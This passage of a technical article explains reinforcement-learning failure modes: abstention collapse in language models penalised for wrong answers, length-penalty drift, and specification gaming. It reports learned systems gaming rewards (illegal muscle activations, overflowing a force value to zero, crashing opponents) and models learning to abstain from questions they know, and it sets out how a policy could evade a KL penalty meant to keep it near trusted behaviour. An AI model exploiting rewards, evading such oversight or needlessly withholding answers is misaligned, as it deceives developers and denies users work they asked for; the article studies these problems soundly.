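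$$p(1-p)\,\big[\,m-\beta\,(v-v_0)\,\big],$$

where v₀ is the original gap.

The factor p(1 − p) multiplies both the reward's push and the pull back to the original model, so both go to zero as the model stops answering. The pull also includes the term v − v₀, which grows as the model moves away from the original, but this growth is only linear, while p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially.

A model that originally answers 88% of questions has v₀ = 2. If v falls to −7, the model answers about one question in 1,100, and with β = 0.01 the KL penalty pulls v back with a strength of only 0.00008. A squared penalty on v itself, (β/2)(v − v₀)², would pull with a strength of 0.09, about 1,100 times as hard. The same difference exists between penalising a squashed action and penalising its pre-activation. The KL penalty also never exceeds about 2.1β, or 0.021 points, even if the model abstains from every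 question.

If the model could learn a separate v for every question, it would keep answering the ones it knows. But the same weights serve all questions. Suppose the model would get half of the questions right 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. With λ = 4.5, answering earns an average of 0.45 points on the easier questions and loses an average of 3.4 on the harder ones, for an overall average loss of 1.475. If the model cannot tell the two kinds apart well, the harder questions lower v for all of them.

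### A collapse that looks like progress

Che and colleagues also predict how fast this happens. Call the average loss per answer D. Once p is small, the basic policy gradient with step size α changes it by about

$$\Delta p=-\alpha D\,p^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p\approx\frac{1}{\alpha D\,n}$$

after n updates. The average reward is −Dp, or about −1/(αn). In the example, with a step size of 0.1, the average reward starts at about −1.3. It reaches about −0.01 after 1,000 updates and −0.001 after 10,000. A developer watching this curve would see steady improvement, although the model answers fewer than one question in 100 by the end of the first 1,000 updates. In the full model that Che and colleagues analyse, the same law holds up to logarithmic factors.

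While most groups still contain several answers, GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the average reward approach zero like 1/n² instead of 1/n. Once answers become so rare that a group contains at most one, a right answer gets an advantage of √(G − 1) and a wrong one −√(G − 1), whatever λ is. The update is then the same as if a wrong answer lost 1 point, so the threshold for answering moves from 82% to 50%. On questions between these two thresholds, the model now learns to give answers that lose points on average under the original rule.

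When every response in a group is an abstention, the rewards are tied and the model learns nothing from the group. Some variants of GRPO discard tied groups and sample new ones. Che and colleagues prove that this does not prevent the collapse. Each update becomes stronger, but the model has to generate proportionally more responses per update.

The theory was tested on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions. The model's first token had to be one of two, one for answering and one for abstaining. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates on all three seeds. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost its knowledge.

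The harder questions caused the collapse. When Che and colleagues removed only the reward signal from those questions, the median stayed at 1.000 throughout. At the end of training, the collapsed model's reward gradient was zero and the gradient of its KL penalty was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the reward gradient in the comparison run was 108. This experiment did not divide the advantages by the standard deviation, so GRPO's changes to the rule cannot have caused the collapse.

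A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly, and its probability of answering the questions stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps before recovering. By the end, the median probability was back at 1.0, although the average was only 0.65. The theory predicts that such recoveries happen but can take an extremely long time, and the smaller model showed no sign of one.

These results strongly support the mechanism, but Che and colleagues chose the mix of questions so that answering everything would lose points. They also did not test refusals in the model's own words. Other groups have trained models with λ = 1 without runaway abstention, possibly because their models were right more often.

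### Moving abstention out of training

The repair that Che and colleagues propose is to make the model answer every question during training and also report its confidence c. The training reward is

$$2\,Y+1-(Y-c)^2,$$

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. After training, the system withholds any answer whose confidence is below the threshold. The slope of the expected reward with respect to c is 2(q − c), which always points towards the true probability and has no factor that vanishes at the extremes.

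The first term prevents a different failure. Without it, the model could score better on hard questions by giving answers certain to be wrong and reporting low confidence. Che and colleagues show that the weight on right answers must be above 1 to prevent this, and they used 2.

In a simulation where the best policy answers 46.9% of questions, the original rule produced a model that answered none, while the repaired version reached 97% of the best possible score. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of good questions answered rose from 47% to around 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model ended up answering 98% of good questions, with 94% accuracy. In these experiments, a small separate component estimated confidence from the model's internal state. The experiments did not test whether confidence that the model states in words would work as well.

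The repair resembles the advice to add an effort penalty only after the agent has learned the task. In both cases, the agent keeps acting while it learns, so it keeps receiving informative rewards. The theorem prover that Li and Shi trained with penalties alone received no such rewards and stopped attempting proofs.

### Answer length

In language models, the closest equivalent to action size is the length of an answer. Answers can grow to the limit the developer has set or shrink to almost nothing, and developers often penalise long ones.

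Even without a penalty, the training objective can favour certain lengths. Standard GRPO divides the update for each answer by its number of tokens, so right answers are reinforced more per token when they are short, and wrong answers are discouraged less per token when they are long. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), a paper on training agents for long interactive tasks, lists this kind of imbalance among four causes of policy drift. According to the paper, it steers the agent towards the short attempts it already makes.

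A length penalty can have a stronger effect than its designer intended when the answers would otherwise all get the same reward. Suppose a model writes two wrong answers of 400 and 600 tokens, and the penalty is 0.0001 points per token. The rewards are −0.04 and −0.06. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the shorter answer an advantage of +1 and the longer one −1. A penalty a hundred times smaller would give the same advantages. On problems that the model never solves, it therefore learns only to write less, much as the car in the valley learns to save fuel before it has found the goal.

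In *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) measured a less obvious effect of length rules. They trained Qwen3.5-2B on mathematics problems with a limit of 2,048 tokens, which about 30% of its answers reached. In some runs, these answers counted as wrong. In others, they were left out of the update but still counted as zeros in the group average. The model's token choices became more random under the first rule and less random under the second.

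This happens because many systems choose each token only from the most likely candidates, but the update treats the text as if it came from the model's full distribution. If the average advantage of the sampled tokens is positive, the update makes likely tokens more likely and those the system never samples less likely, so entropy falls. A negative average has the opposite effect.

GRPO's advantages sum to zero across the answers in a group, but not across their tokens, because longer answers have more tokens. If a right answer has 500 tokens and an advantage of 0.5, and a wrong one has 2,000 tokens and an advantage of −0.5, the average per token is −0.3. Counting over-length answers as wrong makes this average more negative. Leaving them out removes many of the negative advantages and makes the average positive.

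The difference between the two rules disappeared when Wang, Steeves and Liu sampled from the full distribution. In 100-step runs with restricted sampling, adjusting the baseline to make the average zero only delayed a runaway rise in entropy. The remaining drift came from wrong answers, which tended to contain less confident text. Cancelling the estimated drift at every step kept entropy bounded.

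They also trained a model with 9 billion parameters and a penalty on long answers. After ten steps, compared with no correction, making the average zero raised accuracy on new problems by 8.2 points, and making the update use the same restricted distribution as the sampler raised it by 8.8 points. So a length penalty can cause harmful drift in a quantity other than length. The study does not show that length itself ran to an extreme.

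### Where the comparison with continuous actions fails

The abstention experiments reproduce the central trap from continuous control, with p(1 − p) blocking the way back as the derivative of tanh does.

The causes of drift differ more. In the rewardless experiment by Matheron and colleagues, the actor ran to its limit by following a false slope in the critic. GRPO has no critic, so a language model trained with it cannot fail this way. A continuous actor that benefits from a little more force may also try more force still, but tokens have no such order. The extreme for a language model is certainty about which token to choose, and it can approach this even with a perfectly informative reward, because training strengthens whatever has succeeded. *What Broke & Why* describes a feedback loop in which the model explores less, finds fewer new solutions and narrows further. *Entropy-Preserving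 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this collapse in entropy a common problem with algorithms like GRPO, and proves that clipping limits how much entropy can change.

The effect also depends on what the model can do before this training starts. A language model already has many skills that it uses inconsistently, and random training updates can make it use one of them more often. This is why random rewards sometimes raised scores in mathematics. There is no reason to expect the same from a robot that starts with random weights, because it has no skills yet and drifting to full force gives it nothing useful.

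An action penalty has no direct equivalent for tokens, because no token corresponds to zero force. Penalising length or wrong answers can itself push a model towards an extreme, such as saying nothing. The usual substitute is the KL penalty for leaving the original model, but its pull weakens as the model nears an extreme. Che and colleagues note that reversing the direction of the KL divergence would avoid this. In the earlier example, the reversed penalty would keep pulling with a strength of almost 0.01 however far v fell. That would hold the probability of answering at about 0.6%, so the model would still produce some informative answers but abstain from more than 99% of questions.

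## Is this specification gaming, and do penalties help against gaming in general?

A policy that drifts to an extreme action can look just like one that has found a loophole in its reward. Drift is not specification gaming, however, because the extreme action earns no more than any other. A policy that games its specification earns more of the stated reward by acting in a way the designer did not want. A more accurate critic or a better baseline reduces drift but can make gaming worse, because the agent finds the loophole sooner.

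### Telling drift from gaming

Two questions distinguish specification gaming from other failures in most cases: whether the measured return (the total reward the agent received) rose as the policy moved to the extreme, and whether a perfect optimiser of the same reward, with unlimited data and no estimation errors, would choose the same behaviour. In gaming, the answer to both is usually yes. The table applies these questions to examples from earlier sections.

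| Behaviour | Did the return rise? | Would a perfect optimiser do this? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor without a reward runs to its limit | No | It would have no preference | Drift |
| Actor in 1D-TOY always moves right | No | No | Drift, then deadlock |
| Car in the valley stands still | Yes, from about −33 to 0 | No, if all rewards count equally | Do-nothing trap |
| Language model abstains from every question | Yes, from about −1.3 to 0 | No, it would answer what it knows | Do-nothing trap |
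| Bicycle rides in circles | Yes | Yes, every lap earns more | Gaming |

The case of the seller who faces untrained buyers changes category over time, because a very high price is the best choice until the buyers learn and a bad one afterwards.

If both answers are yes, this shows only that the reward favours the extreme action. The designer still has to decide whether the reward should favour it, as it should in emergency braking.

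In a large task, nobody knows what a perfect optimiser would do. A practical substitute is to replace the policy's extreme actions with moderate ones and measure the return under the stated reward over many attempts. If the return stays the same, the reward isn't keeping the policy at the extreme. If it falls, the policy is either gaming the reward or stuck in a local optimum, like the stationary car. Training again with more exploration may then find a higher-scoring policy.

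The diagnosis also affects how strong a penalty has to be. In the earlier example, a penalty with λ = 0.1 kept the action at 0.1 despite the critic's false slope. If a loophole truly increases the reward by 5 points per unit of action, the same penalty leaves the action at 50. Reducing it to 0.1 would require λ = 50, which would also suppress most useful actions.

### Variables that the objective leaves out

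Gaming often involves something that the designer left out of the objective. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), part of an online discussion of Jaron Lanier's essay *The Myth Of AI* (2014), that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, the optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

An optimiser may push a variable that its objective leaves out to an extreme, because variables often compete for the same resources and this can improve the ones the objective includes. If the variable had no connection to the objective, even indirectly, only drift could move it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in its collection of first-hand stories about evolutionary algorithms, which copy the best-scoring designs with random changes. One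 such algorithm designed a lens system that met the formal specification and was twice as good as earlier solutions, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned the pattern into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A human cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy, a stand-in objective that mentions only some of them. The main assumptions are:

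- The human's utility rises with every attribute, and the proxy rises with every attribute it mentions.
- The attributes share limited resources, so the robot eventually has to lower one to raise another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The robot optimises the proxy as far as it can.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, so the state would not be final.

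By the main theorem, this is certain to push the human's utility below any given level if two conditions hold. First, at least one missing attribute can fall far enough. Second, for any level of utility, the possible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set, so moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Without the second condition, there is no such guarantee. Diminishing returns typically satisfy this condition, because further gains in one attribute become worth less than the losses they require in another.

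A factory with two attributes shows how this works. Let x be its output and y the upkeep of its machines, both measured relative to a normal level so that they can be negative. Suppose that

$$U=-e^{-x}-e^{-y}, \qquad x+y\le 2,$$

where U is the human's utility and the limit of 2 represents staff time. The factory starts with x = 0 and y = 2, and the robot's instruction is to maximise output.

| Output | Upkeep | Utility |
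|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1.14 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.74 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.14 |
| 4 | −2 | −7.41 |
| 10 | −8 | −2,981 |

The robot improves the factory until output reaches 1, the best state, but then keeps raising output. The damage depends on how far upkeep can fall. If upkeep cannot go below 0, the robot stops at an output of 2, where the human is no worse off than at the start.

The theorem therefore does not show that every omission is catastrophic. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a system recommends online content, and its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four values can add up to at most 100, so the best total is 20, with each value at 5. If the system maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement, these two rise to about 7.1 and the other two fall to zero. The total drops to 14.1,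 which is a substantial but limited loss.

### What a penalty does in the factory

Suppose the robot instead maximises x − (λ/2)x². Output then stops at 1/λ. With λ = 1, it stops exactly at the best state. With λ = 10, output stops at 0.1 and utility is −1.05, slightly better than at the start. With λ = 0.1, output reaches 10 and utility falls to −2,981.

The argument for penalties is strong because even an excessive penalty leaves the human better off than before, though it wastes most of the possible gain, while one that is too weak allows enormous losses. The designer needs to know only that very high output is suspicious, not exactly what would go wrong.

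But the example favours the penalty, since output is the robot's only reason to neglect upkeep. It also assumes that the robot cuts upkeep no further than its output requires. Once output reaches its target, the proxy gives the same score for any lower level of upkeep, so upkeep could drift downwards without any gain.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two other remedies. The first is to make the robot keep every attribute that the proxy omits constant. If the proxy matches the human's values on the attributes it includes, any gain in the proxy is then a gain for the human. They acknowledge that this is difficult when the list of omitted attributes is long and unknown.

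The second is to change the proxy as the world changes. At each point, it should include the attributes that would add the most utility for the resources they use. In the factory, that is output at first. The human should stop the robot when output reaches 1, where output and upkeep become equally valuable. The guarantee holds only near the current state, so the human must revise the proxy before the robot moves far. The guarantee also assumes that the robot does not waste resources. Without that assumption, the best guarantee comes from switching the robot off immediately.

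### Extreme actions that paid off

In the three cases below, the exploit was an extreme action. The first comes from a competition to control a simulated human with a prosthetic leg. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (Kidziński, Ong and colleagues, 2019) describes the competition and includes a section by each of several teams. A policy had to set the activation of 19 muscles, each between 0 and 1, so that the body walked at a requested speed and in a requested direction.

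Jeremy Watson, one of the competitors, used PPO to train a policy without limiting its actions. The policy appears to have learned to use muscle activations above 1, which made the body stronger than the rules allowed. It scored 9,790 out of 10,000 and was briefly in the top ten. Watson wrote that this happened "without any significant innovation". After Watson limited the actions, the policy trained poorly, and Watson made no final submission.

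The reward already included an action penalty of 0.001 times the sum of the squared activations. Raising all 19 muscles from 1 to 2 would have reduced the reward by an extra 0.057 points per step, when a perfect step earned 10. The organisers had added the penalty to make the walking natural, and it was far too small to keep the actions within the rules. A penalty strong enough to prevent illegal actions would also have discouraged legitimate effort. A hard limit, or a soft bound that starts at 1, fits this problem better because the designer knows exactly which actions are illegal.

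Watson's limited policy may have trained poorly because it had lost its unfair strength, but limits can also cause the saturation problems described earlier. The winning team scored 9,981, so the exploit was not necessary for a high score. Extreme actions within the rules were also useful. The second-place team set every muscle to exactly 0 or 1 to make the search easier, and scored 9,950.

The second case is a program for braking aircraft, from *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998). An incoming aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the program controls the brakes on the cable to stop the aircraft smoothly on the runway. The score was a sum of penalties for stopping in the wrong place and for excessive force on the cable, the aircraft and the pilot, so a perfect program would score zero.

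Lehman and colleagues, who include Feldt, report that in an early version, evolution almost immediately produced programs with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. These programs braked so hard that the force value became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator calculated that the aircraft had experienced no stress.

The reward already included a penalty on force, and the exploit made the force so extreme that the penalty came out as zero. Giving the penalty more weight would not have helped, because it would still have been zero. Feldt's 1998 paper warns that the software evaluating the programs must be free of errors, because every program depends on it.

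The third case, also described by Lehman and colleagues, is a tournament in a 1997 university course. Students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One student evolved a neural network that passed its move coordinates through an exponential function, so a raw output of 20 would become a coordinate of about 485 million.

The evolved program won many games by immediately making a move very far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant move, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a loss. A program that perfectly maximised its number of wins might well have done the same against these opponents. Penalising distance would have stopped it, but only if the student had thought of distance as a danger. Rejecting moves far from any existing piece would also have worked, and would not have required choosing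 a penalty weight.

These stories show that such exploits are possible but not how common they are, because Lehman and colleagues chose the 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for being surprising. The aircraft and board-game programs came from evolution rather than reinforcement learning, but the two questions about return and perfect optimisation apply in the same way.

### Penalties that miss the next exploit

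A penalty covers only the quantity its designer chose, so a system can often find another way to score. Watson's simulated human learned to walk with its legs passing through each other, because the simulator did not check for collisions between them. Watson added a penalty on thigh angle and tried two strengths, but the legs still crossed.

In another story that Lehman and colleagues collected, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms in the same place. When the researchers changed the energy model to prevent this, the algorithm found a result that broke a different law of physics.

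A system can also exploit the penalty itself. GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolution, once had a limit on how much processor time its repaired programs could use. It produced programs that slept forever, which satisfied the limit because they used almost no processor time, but they did no useful work.

Adding a penalty to a reward produces another proxy, which may be better than the first but still leaves things out. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) summarises a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues that no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to be safe from gaming, whatever the true reward. Some proxies are still better than others. A penalty that removes the easiest exploit may be enough if the system cannot find the next one.

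### Staying close to a trusted policy

Instead of listing dangerous actions, a designer can penalise any departure from a policy that already behaves acceptably. As in the abstention experiments, the usual measure is the KL divergence, which for one decision is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)},$$

where π is the new policy and β is the base policy. If the base policy takes an action with probability p₀, making this action certain costs −ln p₀. For an action with a probability of one in a million, the cost is 13.8, and for an action that the base policy never takes, it is infinite.

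This penalty does not depend on the designer foreseeing a particular exploit. It discourages anything the base policy would almost never do, whether or not that involves a large action.

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a weakness in penalizing KL divergence from a base policy. The base policy is usually a model trained to predict what trusted people would do, not the trusted policy. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor assigns some probability to many actions, including ones those people would never take. Suppose it gives such an action a probability of 1%. A new policy that matches the predictor, and so takes that action 1% of the time, has a KL divergence of zero from the predictor but an infinite divergence from the people's policy.

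Their main theorem shows how an agent could use this uncertainty. It concerns an ideal predictor that considers every computable explanation of the people's behaviour and gives shorter explanations more weight. The argument has three steps:

1. For every explanation of how the people act, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, and then predicts that they will maximise the agent's reward.
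2. Until the event occurs, the data fit both explanations equally well. The second is less likely only because it takes a longer program to describe. If it needs b extra bits, its weight is at least 2⁻ᵇ times that of the first.
3. When the event occurs, the predictor therefore still gives the reward-maximising policy a weight of at least 2⁻ᵇ, so following this policy costs at most b bits of KL divergence.

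The number of extra bits can be small, because "maximise the reward" and a simple new event both have short descriptions. If b is 200, the agent can switch to a nearly optimal policy for a total penalty of about 139 in the units used above. If it has a million actions left, this averages 0.00014 per action, which might make almost no difference under an ordinary penalty.

More data about the people do not solve the problem quickly. Cohen and colleagues prove that as the data grow, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complicated extraordinarily slowly. They also argue that replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse, even if the base policy imitated the people perfectly.

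The theorem proves that a dangerous policy with a low penalty exists, not that training will find it. That policy is dangerous only if a near-perfect score on the reward requires bad behaviour. Real language models are also not ideal predictors, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model. They found that it rarely gave simple behaviours a very low probability, and that a model trained from it with a KL penalty exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and say that the systems of the time were too weak to show the full failure.

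They propose a base policy that asks a human for help when it is uncertain, rather than spreading its probability over actions the human might not take. This avoids the problem in theory, but the ideal version is impossible to compute, and they had no practical approximation to test.

### Rare errors with enormous rewards

A KL penalty can also fail when the base policy is trustworthy but the reward occasionally contains a huge error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyse this case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Whether the penalty fails depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger.

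Suppose that, under the base policy, the reward overstates a response's quality by more than t with probability 1/t². This is a heavy tail. Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion responses. Now let the trained policy produce such responses once in a thousand times and otherwise behave as before. The average reward rises by at least 1,000, but the KL divergence is only about

$$0.001\times\ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}} \approx 0.02.$$

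If those responses are otherwise ordinary, the policy is no more useful than before. With even larger errors, the reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence approaches zero. Making the penalty a hundred times stronger would not prevent this.

With a light tail, the same trick requires a large KL divergence. If the probability of an error above t is e⁻ᵗ, making errors above a million this common takes a KL divergence of about 1,000, roughly as much as the reward it gains. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed, the best policies can become arbitrarily useful as the KL penalty weakens. But some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward under heavy-tailed errors without being any more useful than the base model.

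They also measured the tails of reward models, the networks that score a language model's responses during training, and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. This is encouraging for KL penalties, but it covers only the models they tested in 2024. They warn that later rewards could have heavy tails, since many real-world quantities do. A reward with a fixed maximum cannot produce errors of unlimited size. A program that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as in the mathematics training described earlier, therefore avoids this failure, although a model may still find ways to fool the program.

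### Goodhart's law and early stopping

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning, training on a proxy first improves performance on the true objective and later worsens it. Karwowski and colleagues treat this effect as one kind of gaming and explain it geometrically.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The expected return is then a sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards. The possible combinations of frequencies form a shape with flat faces and corners, and each corner is a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. A reward corresponds to a direction, and training moves the policy as far as possible in that direction.

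While the policy is inside the shape, it can move straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, both increase. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it. The new direction still increases the proxy, but it may reduce the true reward.

In one example, a policy has only two frequencies, x between 0 and 1 and y between 0 and 3, both starting at zero. The true reward is x − 0.5y, but the designer has not noticed that y does harm and uses the proxy x + y.

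| Stage | x | y | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x reaches its limit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| y reaches its limit | 1 | 3 | 4 | −0.5 |

The policy first increases x and y equally, which raises the true reward. Once x reaches its limit, only y increases, and the true reward falls below its starting value. Some corner is always optimal for the true reward too, in this case x = 1 and y = 0, so ending at a corner is not in itself a sign of gaming.

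To see how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial tasks with random true rewards and proxies at various distances from them. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so the effect does not depend on a carefully chosen example. But results from random rewards in small tasks are weak evidence of how often it occurs with rewards that people design. Karwowski and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gao and colleagues, who trained language models against an imperfect reward model. The true score also rose and then fell, and the effect was milder with larger reward models and more data.

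The remedy that Karwowski and colleagues propose is to stop training before the policy turns too far. Suppose the designer knows only that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. If the policy moves at an angle φ to the proxy, the true reward cannot fall as long as

$$\varphi+\theta\le 90^\circ.$$

In the example, θ is about 72 degrees. The first stage follows the proxy exactly, so φ is 0 and the move is safe. In the second stage, φ is 45 degrees, so the rule stops training when the true reward is 0.5.

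The rule can also stop training too soon. If the true reward were −0.5x + y, the angle to the proxy would be the same, and training would stop at the same point with the same true reward of 0.5, although continuing would raise it to 2.5. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, early stopping prevented the fall in every case but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average.

Penalties and early stopping both limit how hard a system optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists this approach among the ways to reduce the risk from misspecified objectives. In the factory example, stopping the robot at an output of 1 has the same effect as a penalty with λ = 1. An entropy bonus has a similar effect because it keeps the policy away from the corners. Karwowski and colleagues used the weight on this bonus as one of their two measures of how strongly they optimised the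 proxy.

Early stopping requires an upper bound on the angle θ, but the designer doesn't have to identify the missing variable. If the designer overlooks an important variable, the estimate of θ may be too small, and training will then continue after the true reward has begun to fall.
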